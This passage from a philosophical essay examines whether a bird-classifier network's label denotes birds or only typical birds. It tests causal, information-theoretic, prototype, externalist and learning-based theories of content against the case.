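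f(K, S, t, m) = (number of times Ks have caused t in S) / (number of times Ks have caused any symbol in S)

Horses cause perhaps only 5 per cent of a person's thoughts of horses, because conversation and reasoning prompt the rest. But when a horse makes this person think of anything, "horse" is almost always among the thoughts, and Rupert puts the success rate above 99 per cent. A cow on a dark night may also cause "horse", but cows usually cause other thoughts, so their success rate is low. "Horse" therefore denotes horses, and the thought caused by the cow is a false alarm.

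The principle covers only symbols that aren't made up of other symbols, and only cases in which the thinker has no intentions that help settle what the symbol stands for. Rupert's most likely example is an infant's symbol for physical objects. The bird label meets the second condition because the network has no intentions, but Rupert developed the theory for human thought and distrusts examples from simpler creatures.

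To apply the theory to the table of 1,000 encounters, we assume that the network always assigns some class, so another label fires whenever the bird label doesn't. The success rates of birds and typical birds then equal the label's recall for them, 0.865 and 0.95. Lookalikes have a rate of only 0.10, so the theory rightly rejects bats. But if we allow typical birds as a candidate, the theory selects them over birds because their success rate is higher.

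The result depends on whether the missed birds set off other labels, because Rupert's denominator leaves out things that cause no symbol at all. Suppose the eighteen missed atypical birds set off no label, while the nine missed typical birds set off wrong ones. The rate for birds is then 173/182, which is just above 0.95. A penguin that the network classifies as a seal therefore counts against the full reading and one that it leaves unlabeled doesn't, even though the two misses are equally bad for someone who relies on the label to find birds.

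A referee raised a similar case with Rupert, pointing out that stereotypical tigers are bound to have a higher success rate than tigers as a whole. Rupert answers that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind. He adds that a symbol can denote more than one kind if their rates are roughly equal and far above the rest. We could apply this to birds at 0.865 and typical birds at 0.95, with lookalikes far behind at 0.10. The label would then denote both groups, which together are just the birds, and the full reading would be right.

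This works only because the network encounters few penguins. If atypical birds outnumbered typical ones by nine to one, the rate for birds would fall to 0.185, far below 0.95. Rupert also suggests using statistical significance to decide when one kind's lead is large enough. This makes the problem worse, because any lasting difference becomes significant after enough encounters.

If these answers fail, Rupert is willing to accept the result. He doubts that any good psychological explanation requires the extension of the most basic symbols to include all tigers rather than just the stereotypical ones. Applied to the bird label, his view is that we should accept the narrow reading unless something we want to explain requires the label's extension to include penguins.

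### Mutual information

The psychologist Marius Usher and the philosopher Chris Eliasmith base their theories on mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things depend on each other statistically. Usher's theory appeared in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), and holds that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out his two conditions. Writing R for representations and S for things in the world, Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every other j:

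1. log [P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) / P(Rᵢ)] > log [P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) / P(Rᵢ)]
2. log [P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) / P(Sᵢ)] > log [P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) / P(Sᵢ)]

Condition 1 compares the possible causes of one representation, while condition 2 compares different representations as signs of the same thing. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, explains why it matters which probability we use. A vulnerable animal may have a symbol for danger that occurs very often, usually when there is no danger. Even so, danger may be more likely than anything else to set the symbol off.

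Condition 1 applies when choosing between "bird" and "typical bird" for one label. P(Rᵢ) is the same for both, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order, so the comparison is again between 0.865 and 0.95. In base 2, the scores are 2.19 bits for birds and 2.32 for typical birds, so Usher's measure agrees with Rupert's.

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, proposes the "statistical dependence hypothesis" that the referent of a neural state is the set of causes outside the system that has the highest statistical dependence with the state across all stimulus conditions. His "referent" corresponds to a label's extension, and he uses "content" for the properties that the state ascribes to the referent. He requires causes because some dependences are accidental, as when a clock in Ottawa strikes twelve just as he goes to lunch in Montreal. The causes must be outside the system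 because a brain state probably depends most on another brain state.

Eliasmith states the hypothesis in words and names mutual information as a good measure of dependence. The standard formula, for a category S and a label R, is

I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) log₂ [p(s, r) / (p(s) p(r))]

where the sum covers every combination of the thing's being in the category or not and the label's firing or not. Unlike Usher's conditions, this averages over all encounters, including those on which the label is silent.

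We can calculate the bird label's mutual information with each category as a reduction in uncertainty. Before we know anything about the thing in front of the camera, the uncertainty about whether the label will fire is 0.701 bits. If we learn whether the thing is a bird, the average uncertainty falls to 0.233 bits, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. If we learn instead whether it is a typical bird, the average uncertainty falls to 0.182 bits, so the mutual information is 0.52 bits. This measure also links the label more strongly to typical birds than to birds in general.

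Suppose the label fires for 12 of the 20 atypical birds instead of 2, and everything else stays the same. The efficiency of birds rises to 183/200, or 0.915, which is still below 0.95, but the mutual information now favours "bird".

| Atypical birds in the sample | Efficiency: birds | Efficiency: typical birds | Mutual information: "bird" | Mutual information: "typical bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
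| 20, and the label fires for 2 | 0.865 | 0.95 | 0.47 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 20, and the label fires for 12 | 0.915 | 0.95 | 0.52 bits | 0.49 bits |
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

The two measures diverge because "bird" groups the atypical birds with robins, while "typical bird" groups them with bats and trucks. Mutual information is higher for whichever grouping puts together things with more similar effects on the label. When the label fires for atypical birds 10 per cent of the time, they resemble non-birds, for which it fires 2 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, they are closer to typical birds. The grouping with higher mutual information changes from "typical bird" to "bird" when the label goes from firing for 8 out of 20 atypical birds to 9 out of 20.

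Artiga and Sebastián present Usher's inequalities as a precise summary of Eliasmith's idea, but the middle row of the table shows that the two can give different answers. It also shows that a purely statistical theory can support the full reading of a label that works worse on atypical members. The label in that row fails to fire for 8 of the 20 atypical birds, and under Eliasmith's hypothesis these failures are errors. The original label, which fires for only 2 of the 20, has the narrow reading under both theories.

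### Ever narrower candidates

A candidate scores higher on efficiency if it leaves out things the label misses, and there is no penalty for leaving out things the label detects. Suppose 40 of the 180 typical birds are robins, and the label fires for every robin. Robins then have a success rate of 1, which is higher than the rate for typical birds, even though other things cause 150 of the label's 190 firings. A kingfisher that the network encountered once and classified correctly would also score 1. Requiring a statistically significant lead would exclude the kingfisher but, given enough encounters, not the robins.

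Mutual information gives "robin" only 0.10 bits, because learning that something isn't a robin tells us little about whether the label will fire. But it doesn't prevent narrowing in general. Suppose the nine typical birds that the label missed were all in poor light and the other 171 were all in good light. "Typical bird in good light" then scores 0.57 bits, against 0.52 for "typical bird". As with intersection over union, the full list of things that set off the label gets the highest possible score, here 0.70 bits, so if any set of things may be a candidate, the label is again never wrong.

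Eliasmith has a partial answer. He rejects the suggestion that a symbol for dogs refers to "dogs or this cat under these conditions", because the hypothesis compares causes across all stimulus conditions, and it makes no sense to do that for something defined by one of them. This argument rules out "typical bird in good light" but not "typical bird", unless a penguin's shape counts as an unfavourable condition for seeing a bird. Eliasmith's examples of conditions are distance, illumination and relative velocity, though he concedes that gradual changes in conditions can be hard to distinguish from gradual changes in the thing itself.

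He has a different answer to "dogs or this cat" that doesn't mention conditions. Across all conditions, the cat's strongest dependence is with the symbol for cats, so the symbol for dogs can't refer to it. If the bird network also has a label for bats, this reasoning correctly assigns bats to that label. But if the network has a good label for penguins, the same reasoning assigns penguins to that label and excludes them from "bird", although penguins are birds.

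Usher's condition 2 has a similar effect. Suppose 99 per cent of the penguin label's firings come from penguins. The probability of a bird is then at least 0.99 when the penguin label fires, but only 0.91 when the bird label does. The penguin label is the better sign of a bird, so the bird label no longer meets the condition for representing birds. It can still meet the condition for typical birds, because the penguin label is a poor sign of those. Adding an accurate label for a subgroup can therefore narrow the content of the more general label, even if the general label still responds to the same things.

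### What the network has met

If the 1,000 encounters had included no atypical birds, the two candidate categories would have had the same members in the sample. They would then have had the same efficiency and the same mutual information, as the last row of the table shows, and no other statistic calculated from the sample could have distinguished them.

Whether "bird" or "typical bird" scores higher also depends on which non-birds are in the sample. Suppose the label fires for 10 of the 20 atypical birds. In the full sample, "bird" scores 0.51 bits and "typical bird" scores 0.495. If we remove the 700 "other things", leaving only birds and lookalikes, "typical bird" scores 0.51 and "bird" scores 0.49. The network, the birds and the response rates are the same in both calculations. If we also remove the lookalikes, the sample contains only birds and "bird" scores 0 bits, because a category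 that covers everything in the sample carries no information about when the label fires.

Harnad argues in *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* that all category learning depends on the alternatives. We learn to recognise edible mushrooms by finding features that distinguish them from the poisonous ones we might confuse them with, not from everything else in the universe. An experienced picker from Soviet Georgia may therefore make a fatal mistake in the American state of Georgia, where different poisonous species grow.

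Harnad also imagines a machine that sorts simple pictures of trees and animals. It draws a line across a critical part of the picture and counts how often the line crosses the figure. It labels the figure an animal if there are two or more crossings, since most animals have several legs, and a tree if there are fewer. This works perfectly until the pictures include a tree with a forked trunk, which the machine labels an animal, or a stork on one leg, which it labels a tree. For the category "animal", the forked tree is a false alarm and the stork is a miss. The machine would have to revise its features, though the old ones were "approximately" right for the earlier pictures.

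A bird network that learned from photographs of robins, sparrows, cats and trucks is like this machine. The typical bird outline was enough to distinguish the birds from everything else in its training photographs. Its later failure with penguins shows that this feature was inadequate for a wider range of animals, but not that the network had learned "typical bird" instead of "bird", since nothing in its examples would separate the two. Harnad's argument doesn't settle which of these the label denotes, and he stresses that his theory is about sorting and labelling, not meaning. The argument does make it harder to infer from the misses alone that the label denotes "typical bird".

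Even if a network were tested under what Eliasmith calls "all stimulus conditions", the mutual information would still depend on the sample. He notes that we can't examine every condition in the real world, because we can't turn a dog gradually into a cat. Engineers can do this with images, and could test the network on every stage between a robin and a penguin. But they would have to decide how many images of each stage to include, and the mutual information depends on that decision.

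Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's mental state represents. This objection doesn't quite apply to efficiency when the kinds are separate, because killing bees doesn't change how often a surviving bee sets off the state. But it does apply when one kind contains another. The efficiency of birds is an average over robins and penguins, so if the penguins died out, it would rise from 0.865 to 0.95, and typical birds would no longer have a higher efficiency than birds in general.

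### Natural kinds as the only candidates

Rupert answers all these rivals by letting only natural kinds compete. He admits that without this restriction his theory could not solve the disjunction problem, because "horse, or cow that looks like a horse on a dark night" would have an excellent success rate. The restriction also excludes sensory patterns, such as the image of a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that whenever a dog causes a symbol by way of a sensory pattern, the pattern causes the symbol too, so the pattern is at least as efficient as the dog.

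He defends the restriction in two ways. First, he argues that a causal theory aims to explain meaning in terms that the other sciences already provide. We start with a list of symbols and a list of the kinds those sciences recognise, and look for a relation between them. The list of kinds doesn't include "cow on a dark night" or "every solid object that has ever shattered a windscreen", even though we can define the second in purely physical terms. Second, he argues that psychology explains more when it assumes that people's symbols for natural kinds refer to uniform kinds. He mentions studies in which children as young as four or five treat words for natural kinds differently from words for artefacts.

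The argument about children doesn't apply to the bird network without further evidence, since nobody has shown that the network treats birds differently from trucks. The argument about the sciences applies more widely, but it would leave many labels without a candidate for their content. "Toy", "pet" and "harmful request" are ordinary categories for a classifier, but none is a natural kind on Rupert's definition.

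Even for birds, the restriction doesn't guarantee the full reading. If all the typical birds in the table are songbirds, "songbird" covers the same 180 encounters as "typical bird", and biologists recognise songbirds as a group, even though "typical bird" may not be a scientific kind. Robins are also a natural kind if any species is. Rupert considers counting the overlap of two natural kinds as a natural kind, so that a male chimpanzee could have a simple symbol for females in heat, but he is uneasy because someone could then construct a counterexample by choosing the right overlap.

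Mimicry is a problem for Rupert's theory even when the kinds are beyond dispute. Artiga and Sebastián describe the dronefly, a harmless insect that escapes predators because it resembles the honeybee. As droneflies spread, the look protects bees less, and bees may evolve to look less like typical bees. A predator's "bee" state could then respond to droneflies more often than to bees. Droneflies are as natural a kind as bees, so on Rupert's theory the state would represent droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián object that the predator's behaviour would then be mysterious, because it would be avoiding harmless prey that it had correctly identified.

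Rupert discusses a case very similar to the bird label, in which a person's symbol "dog" responds well to some sorts of dog and badly to others. He accepts that his principle alone would make the symbol refer only to the dogs it responds to well. To cover the rest, he appeals to the person's intention that "dog" refer to a kind that includes all the samples, both those the symbol picks up easily and those it often misses. Of the kinds that include them all, dogs have the highest success rate. A person can have such an intention, but the bird network can't, so on Rupert's theory its label refers only to the species that reliably set it off.

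## Recognition and denotation in human concepts

People, like the bird network, are worse at detecting atypical birds than typical ones. They take longer to recognise atypical birds and make more mistakes about them. We nevertheless take a speaker's word "bird" to cover penguins, and we would correct someone who denied that a penguin is a bird. Something other than the speaker's skill at recognising birds must justify this.

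### Good and bad examples

In 1973 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch reported that people readily rate how good an example each member of a category is. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis 1999) reproduces some of her results for fruit, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7. Apples scored 1.3; plums, pineapples and strawberries 2.3; figs 4.7; and olives 6.2. For the most part, such ratings do not simply follow how common or familiar the items are.

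Rosch and Mervis cite several studies in which these ratings predicted how people performed on other tasks. When people answer questions such as "Is a robin a bird?" as fast as they can, they give correct answers sooner and make fewer errors for typical members. The bird label also makes more errors on atypical birds, but it misses nine penguins in ten, an error rate nobody would expect of adults.

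Prototype theorists explain the pattern by similarity. They often use a measure devised by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which compares two sets of features, I and J:

Sim(I, J) = a f(I ∩ J) − b f(I − J) − c f(J − I)

Here f weights the individual features, and a, b and c weight the shared features and the two sets of unshared ones. If every weight is 1, the score is the number of shared features minus the number of unshared ones. Laurence and Margolis apply this to a simplified bird prototype with six features: it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken has only one, laying eggs, and scores 1 − 5 = −4.

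On the same list, a penguin also scores −4. A small insect-eating bat has three of the features and scores 3 − 3 = 0. No threshold on this score would include the penguin and exclude the bat.

A better list of features would separate a category's members from everything else. Hampton points out that "feathered bipedal creature" fits all birds and nothing else. But a bird that has lost all its feathers is still a bird, and a convincing toy tiger is not a tiger. Laurence and Margolis stress that everyone knows this, so people don't accept that matching a prototype decides what belongs to a category.

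### Odd and even numbers

The ratings might suggest that membership comes in degrees, so that an olive is less of a fruit than an apple. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested this reasoning on four categories with exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). They also used four everyday categories that other psychologists had already studied (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable).

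Their first experiment repeated Rosch's rating task, and people graded the members of both sorts of category. They rated 8, for example, as a better even number than 34. In the second experiment, people were faster to confirm that something belonged to a category when it was a better example, again in both sorts of category. In the third, the experimenters asked new participants whether membership was a matter of degree, and then gave them the rating task. According to Laurence and Margolis, the participants all agreed that a number either is even or isn't, and many took the same view of fruit. They still tended to rate 8 as a better even number than 34.

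Armstrong and colleagues concluded that typicality experiments can't reveal how a concept is structured, since they give the same results for concepts that surely have different structures. Laurence and Margolis think this may go too far. Typicality ratings could reflect a prototype that people use to identify things quickly, even if they don't believe membership is graded.

On either interpretation, graded recognition entails neither a graded extension nor a narrow one. Suppose people in a hurry denied that 34 is even one time in ten but never denied that 8 is even. We would say they had made mistakes about even numbers, not that they meant "small and even" by "even".

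Treating typicality as a degree of membership also gives strange results when categories combine. Some prototype theorists adopted fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Its degree of membership in two sets at once is the smaller of its degrees in each, and its degree in the complement of a set is 1 minus its degree in the set. Laurence and Margolis, following Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, consider a striped apple that is an apple to degree 0.3. It is therefore "not an apple" to degree 0.7, which makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.3, when the degree should be 0 because nothing can be both.

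However, people don't always classify things consistently. Hampton found that they accept chairs as furniture and car seats as chairs, but not car seats as furniture. He and his colleagues also asked people about borderline items, such as whether an avocado is a fruit, and found that an item's typicality predicted almost perfectly how likely people were to include it. Membership may really be graded where a category has no settled boundary, though penguins are clearly birds. The even-number example shows only that we can't infer graded membership from typicality ratings or slower recognition.

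The experiments don't explain what makes a penguin a bird in the speaker's sense of the word. We know why "even" covers 34, because people can state the rule and apply it, but few people could state a comparable rule for birds.

### A quick test and a careful one

Some psychologists have proposed that ordinary concepts contain something like the missing rule. In their *dual theories*, a concept has a quick identification procedure, which relies on typical signs, and a core, which people consult when they have more time. Edward Smith and his colleagues gave the example of gender. Clothes, hair and voice allow quick identification, while the core might concern sexual organs.

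A dual theory can explain how someone makes a mistake by their own standard. Laurence and Margolis describe Jane, who takes a vine for a snake while walking nervously through the jungle. If her core concept of a snake determines what counts as one, her quick reaction was an error she could have discovered herself. Similarly, a person who overlooks a penguin at a glance could correct the mistake on reflection.

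In 1974 Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed an early model of this sort, in which people first compare two things for overall similarity and answer at once if it is very high or very low. Otherwise, they check the defining features, as they would have to for a penguin or a bat. This check should prevent most mistakes, so the model predicts that the remaining errors will be fast. Hampton found in 1979 that people's errors tend to be very slow, which suggests that difficult cases don't end in a reliable check.

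The core also needs content of its own. Laurence and Margolis object that if it is a definition, we again face the problem that almost nobody has managed to define an ordinary concept. If it is only a more careful test, the concept changes whenever the test does. Two people who associate different symptoms with measles would then have different concepts, so they couldn't disagree about how to tell whether someone has measles.

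Adding a slower, better classifier to the bird network would raise a similar difficulty. It could correct some of the first classifier's misses, but it would have misses too, and we would still need to know which category it was supposed to detect.

### Pet fish

Fodor went further and denied that recognition is part of any concept. In *Having Concepts*, he holds that having the concept of a C consists in being able to think about Cs "as such", not in being able to tell Cs from other things. If he is right, we can't determine the extension of a person's concept from the things they can recognise, contrary to the recognition version of indicator semantics.

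One of his arguments turns on how concepts combine. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, sets out the steps before criticising them:

1. People can think indefinitely many thoughts because they build complex concepts out of simpler ones.
2. Anyone who has a complex concept must therefore have its parts, and what the complex concept refers to depends on what the parts refer to.
3. A property is essential to a concept only if it "composes", which means that the concept has the property if and only if the complex concepts that contain it have it too.
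4. The ability to recognise instances does not compose.
5. So the ability to recognise instances is not essential to any concept.

Fodor justifies the third step by arguing that anyone who has a complex concept must meet the requirements for having the concepts it contains. Suppose that having the concept "red" required abilities A, B and C, while having "red apple" required A, B and some other abilities, but not C. Someone could then have the concept of a red apple without having the concept of red.

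The best-known example for the fourth step is "pet fish". Typical pets are furry and affectionate, and typical fish are grey, medium-sized and wild, but typical pet fish are small and brightly coloured and live in bowls. Someone might be excellent at recognising good examples of pets and of fish, yet unable to recognise a goldfish as a good example of a pet fish, because it is a poor example of both a pet and a fish. Fodor and Lepore use the requirement that meanings combine to argue against a range of theories, including those that identify a word's meaning with a stereotype and those that require an ability to recognise some of the things the word applies to.

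Recanati accepts that recognition does not compose, but rejects the third step. Suppose that having the concept "water" requires being able to recognise water in normal conditions. Anyone who has the concept "water tank" also has the concept "water", and so can recognise water. The requirement carries over from the simple concept to the complex one, which is all the second step needs. It doesn't follow that the person must be able to recognise water tanks. In his view, Fodor's argument fails because it treats this stronger kind of inheritance as if it were the weaker one.

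Fodor sometimes replied that his principle explains why a complex concept inherits the requirements of its parts, while his critics only stipulate that it does. Recanati answers that no stipulation is needed, because if "water" is literally part of "water tank", having the whole concept already involves having the part and meeting its requirements. This seems right, and it means that the pet fish example doesn't rule out concepts that depend partly on recognition.

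However, Recanati's reply does little to support the narrow reading. Both philosophers hold that the reference of a complex concept depends on the reference of its parts, and that recognition doesn't combine in this way. Recognising typical birds could therefore be necessary for having the concept "bird" without determining which things the concept applies to.

The way people combine "bird" with other words also supports the full reading. Speakers call penguins and ostriches "flightless birds" without any sense of contradiction. Typical birds fly, so if "bird" denoted only typical birds, "flightless bird" would apply to almost nothing. A defender of the narrow reading could say that "bird" changes its meaning in this phrase, but would then have to say the same about "atypical bird" and "bird that I wouldn't recognise". This argument doesn't carry over to a classifier whose bird state never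 combines with anything else.

### Samples and sameness of kind

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that what many terms refer to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. As Laurence and Margolis describe this view, people use a term in contact with some members of a kind, and it refers to all and only the members of that kind, whatever the speakers believe about them. If speakers had used "bird" in contact with robins and sparrows but had never seen a penguin, the word would still cover penguins, because they are the same kind of thing.

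The main evidence is that people can be badly wrong about something and still be thinking about it. People once attributed smallpox to evil spirits or "bad blood". We say that they were mistaken about smallpox, but if these beliefs had defined their concept, they would have been right about some other ailment. The symptoms wouldn't define it either, since someone can have either the disease or its symptoms without the other. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, add that if people's beliefs defined their concepts, those who disagreed about the cause of the bubonic plague would have been talking about different things.

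A kind can also lose its familiar appearance. Gold is no longer yellow when it becomes a gas, but it is still gold. A detector that relied on colour would miss the gas, but we wouldn't conclude that the word "gold" didn't apply to it.

Psychological findings offer some support. Malt observes that natural kind concepts seem to have something much more like a core than artefact concepts do, although people often can't name a set of features that defines the kind. If sameness of kind fixes a concept's extension, that would explain how the extension could be firm even when the person who has the concept can't define it.

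Every sample belongs to many kinds at once, which creates what philosophers call the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Contact with a cat is also contact with a mammal, a living thing and a material object, so contact alone doesn't explain why "cat" refers to cats. Samples of robins and sparrows don't settle whether a word applies to penguins, because robins and sparrows are both songbirds and birds, and only the wider kind includes penguins. Adding a duck to the samples would rule out "songbird" but not "animal".

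The speaker therefore needs some way to settle how broad the kind is, perhaps through an intention like the one Rupert described, so part of the explanation again lies in the speaker's mind. Laurence and Margolis also note that philosophers disagree about how far this treatment extends beyond names and natural kinds. It is hard to see what hidden nature could determine whether something is a toy or a harmful request.

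### Letting others decide

A speaker can also rely on other people to settle what a word covers. *Deference* is a readiness to let others, or facts they point out, correct one's use of a word. Putnam's example is the elm and the beech. Suppose a gardener can't tell these trees apart, and everything she believes about elms is equally true of beeches. If she orders an elm and the nursery delivers a beech, she hasn't received what she ordered. Her word "elm" denotes elms because she shares it with people who can tell the difference.

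Tyler Burge made a similar point with arthritis, a disease of the joints. A patient who thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh has a false belief about arthritis. We don't credit him with a true belief about some wider complaint that only he calls "arthritis". He will usually accept the doctor's correction. Someone who believes penguins aren't birds is in a comparable position, though she draws the boundary too narrowly rather than too widely.

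Hampton defends prototype theory in part by appealing to corrections of this sort. Critics had objected that if a person's word means whatever their prototype contains, then someone whose prototype of a snake includes sliminess would be right to say "snakes are slimy". Hampton replies that individuals don't control what their words mean. Someone who touches a snake will find that it isn't slimy, and other speakers enforce rules about how to use the word. People should be willing to defer to both experience and other speakers.

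But not everyone can defer to someone else, because then nobody's use would settle what the word applies to. Zoologists must have some reason for counting penguins as birds, and if the reason is that penguins are the same kind of thing as robins, zoologists face the qua problem too.

Another objection is that deference may explain what a word means in public without explaining what an individual thinks. A child who applies "bird" only to things that fly may have a concept narrower than the word's public meaning. Her response to being corrected is some evidence of which concept she has. If she says she was wrong about birds, she was already aiming at the wider category. If she insists she meant only the flying ones, her concept may have been narrow.

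### A prototype that links without defining

Eric Margolis argues that a prototype can have a role even if samples or other people settle the extension. In his account, it acts as a *sustaining mechanism*, linking the mind to a kind without defining it. In their joint work, Laurence and Margolis treat a concept as a simple symbol connected with several bodies of information. They suggest that many concepts have an associated prototype that isn't part of what makes them the concepts they are.

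When a robin hops across the lawn, for example, its appearance matches a person's prototype of a bird and activates her symbol for birds. Another person might recognise it as a bird by its song. They can share the concept even though they recognise birds in different ways, just as two thermometers can measure the same temperature by different means.

Laurence and Margolis argue that a person may have a concept without having a prototype for it. Someone who has never read a Don DeLillo novel may not know what is typical of them. If she knows that a certain shop usually stocks his books, she can still infer that the shop probably has the latest one, and she can classify it as a DeLillo book when she finds it there.

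But a prototype alone doesn't seem to link the mind to the right thing. As Fodor's test showed for the bird label, a mechanism that responds only to the typical look picks out whatever looks like a typical bird. The mechanism also needs a way to pick out birds when appearances mislead.

Human concepts may separate recognition from denotation, because people treat typical features as evidence of membership. Laurence and Margolis distinguish the features a person takes as signs that something belongs to a category from the features she thinks make it a member. Someone who takes flight and feathers as signs of a bird can stop calling a toy a bird and still call a plucked chicken one.

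This account risks circularity, because treating flight as a sign that something is a bird seems to require the concept "bird". But a more general disposition might be enough. Without having a concept of any particular kind, a child could assume that things that look and behave alike usually share a deeper nature, and give that nature priority over appearances. A robin's appearance would then be her first clue to the kind, and later discoveries could correct it.

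### Broomhilda's mouse

We can test these sources of the full reading, and recognition as a criterion, on Broomhilda, the girl who practises mouse-catching on shrews. In Cummins's *Covariance II*, she has never seen a mouse, and perhaps nobody has for generations. Only shrews have ever set off her symbol, so its precision as a mouse detector is 0. The symbol would therefore denote shrews under the recognition version of indicator semantics. Rupert's success rate and the measures based on mutual information would give the same result if we applied them only to her encounters.

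This gets her thoughts wrong. If she brought home a shrew when she needed the potion, the potion wouldn't work and she would have failed by her own standard, however well the shrew matched everything she had practised on.

Her own samples can't explain this, because they were all shrews. The tribe's earlier encounters with mice might explain it, if people who had met mice passed the word down to her. She can also defer to the medicine woman, who knows how to make the potion, but the final test is whether the potion works. Like the person who touches a snake, she accepts that the result can show she was wrong.

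Someone might object that Broomhilda's symbol is not simple and means something like "the animal that works in the potion". Her case would then not count against theories of how simple symbols get their content. Cummins replies that one could easily make up a similar story for another symbol, such as one for the colour puce. He doesn't tell that story, and the objection has some force against his use of the example.

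Recognition still fails as a general criterion, because Broomhilda can think about mice whether her symbol is simple or complex. She has ways other than recognition to connect the symbol with mice. The bird label, by contrast, responds to most of the birds the network is shown, but nothing else in the network has to depend on whether they are birds.

### What these accounts require beyond a detector

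No account requires everything on this list, but each of them asks for at least one thing that a detector may lack:

- The thinker treats typical features as evidence, and can give up a classification when the evidence turns out to be misleading.
- The thinker's symbol has a connection with samples, and something settles which of their many kinds it stands for.
- The thinker shares the symbol with others and accepts correction from those who know more.
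- The thinker has a purpose that can fail when recognition goes wrong, as Broomhilda's would if she brought home a shrew.
- The thinker can use the symbol when no instance is present and combine it with others, as in "flightless bird".

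## Training and the function of a label

The bird network has a training history, though it has no intentions and no fellow speakers. Engineers showed it photographs that people had marked "bird" or "not bird", and a program adjusted its weights whenever its answers disagreed with the marks. Several philosophers have argued that a history of this kind can give a state its content. If they are right, a label denotes whatever training shaped it to track. A missed penguin is then an error as long as training shaped the label to track birds. It is hard to say, however, what a given course of training shaped a label to track.

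### The learning period

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, compares the brain with a map. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake and there is only a field, because people gave blue ink the job of carrying that information. Nobody assigns jobs to neural structures, but Dretske proposes that they acquire them during learning.

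His example is a child learning what a bird is. A teacher shows the child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. His account does not explain how this happens. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so the child has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

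Dretske's strict condition, a probability of 1, might also hold during the learning period. He points out that we always calculate such probabilities by treating some conditions as fixed. When we read a voltmeter, for example, we assume that its spring is still stiff. If a lesson contains robins, cats and trucks but no bats, a well-trained "bird" label can guarantee that a bird is present when it fires, because nothing else in the lesson would trigger it. The label can lose this guarantee in deployment, where there may be bats, just as a bird's brain state no longer indicates monarchs where viceroys are common.

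Even in a perfect lesson, a response carries more than one piece of information. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to say "water" at the right moments also says it only when oxygen atoms are present. Dretske says we can test what the child has learned by offering things that contain oxygen atoms but aren't water, such as rust and air. The child doesn't call them water. The properties that cause the response determine what the child has learned, and they are the ones that carry information about water.

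The same test is awkward for the bird label, because the typical look of a bird seems to be what triggers it. By Dretske's criterion, this look is what the network has learned. A similar problem arises for the child in his own example. When the child ignores rust, Dretske takes this as evidence of what "water" means to the child, but when the child responds to an aeroplane, he counts the response as a mistake about birds. The response could equally show that the child had learned something like "winged thing in the air", so Dretske needs a standard other than the child's responses to call it a mistake. He also allows that a beginner's concept may only approximate ours, which fits the narrow reading of the label better than the full one.

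### One more photograph before the end

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that Fodor made to the learning period in his 1984 paper. The first is that learning has no clear end. Children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and perhaps nobody ever finishes learning it.

This objection is weaker against a network, because engineers know exactly when its weights last changed. But they often stop training because the score has levelled off or the money has run out, and they may resume a month later with new photographs. The date of the last update doesn't show whether the misses in between were part of the learning period, and therefore not yet errors, or whether the first stop settled the content and the second round of training changed it.

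The second objection is that a student's lessons in using a symbol for dogs fit "fox or dog" as well as they fit "dog". Suppose the student sees a fox just after the lessons end, and it sets the symbol off. Dretske wants to call this an error. But if the fox had appeared just before the lessons ended, it would have set the symbol off then too.

We can carry out this experiment on a network. Engineers can save copies of the weights during training and show a bat in silhouette to the copy from just before the last update. If the bat activates the label in the finished network, it will almost certainly activate it in this copy too, because one update changes very little. The label will also fail to activate for the same penguins. It therefore has practically the same detection set at the end of training as it has in use.

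Dretske's defender can reply that training involves correction as well as response. If the bat had been in the training set with the mark "not bird", the label's response would have raised the network's error score, and the program would have weakened that response. If a penguin had been in the set with the mark "bird", the program would have strengthened the label's response to it. Correction therefore distinguishes bats from birds even while the label still responds to both.

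But the bat was not in the training set, so the mark it would have received depends on what the annotators understood by "bird". Fodor objected that the learning story likewise depends on what the teacher meant the student to learn. A theory meant to explain how thoughts get their content can't rely on the content of the teacher's thoughts.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain all meaning in this way. It matters less if we only want to know what the bird label denotes, since we can take the annotators' thoughts for granted. If we do, the label's content is at least partly derived, as the vending machine's is. But it is still more closely tied to the network than the word on the designers' list, because the annotators' marks helped determine every weight.

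### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories generalise this approach by tying a state's content to its function. The column of mercury in a simple thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, so one could use the same tube to measure either, and what it measures depends on what it is for. An item can also keep a function that it fails to perform. The pineal gland has the function of releasing the hormone melatonin, and a defective gland that releases none still has this function. In the same way, a label could have the function of detecting birds and fail to detect a penguin.

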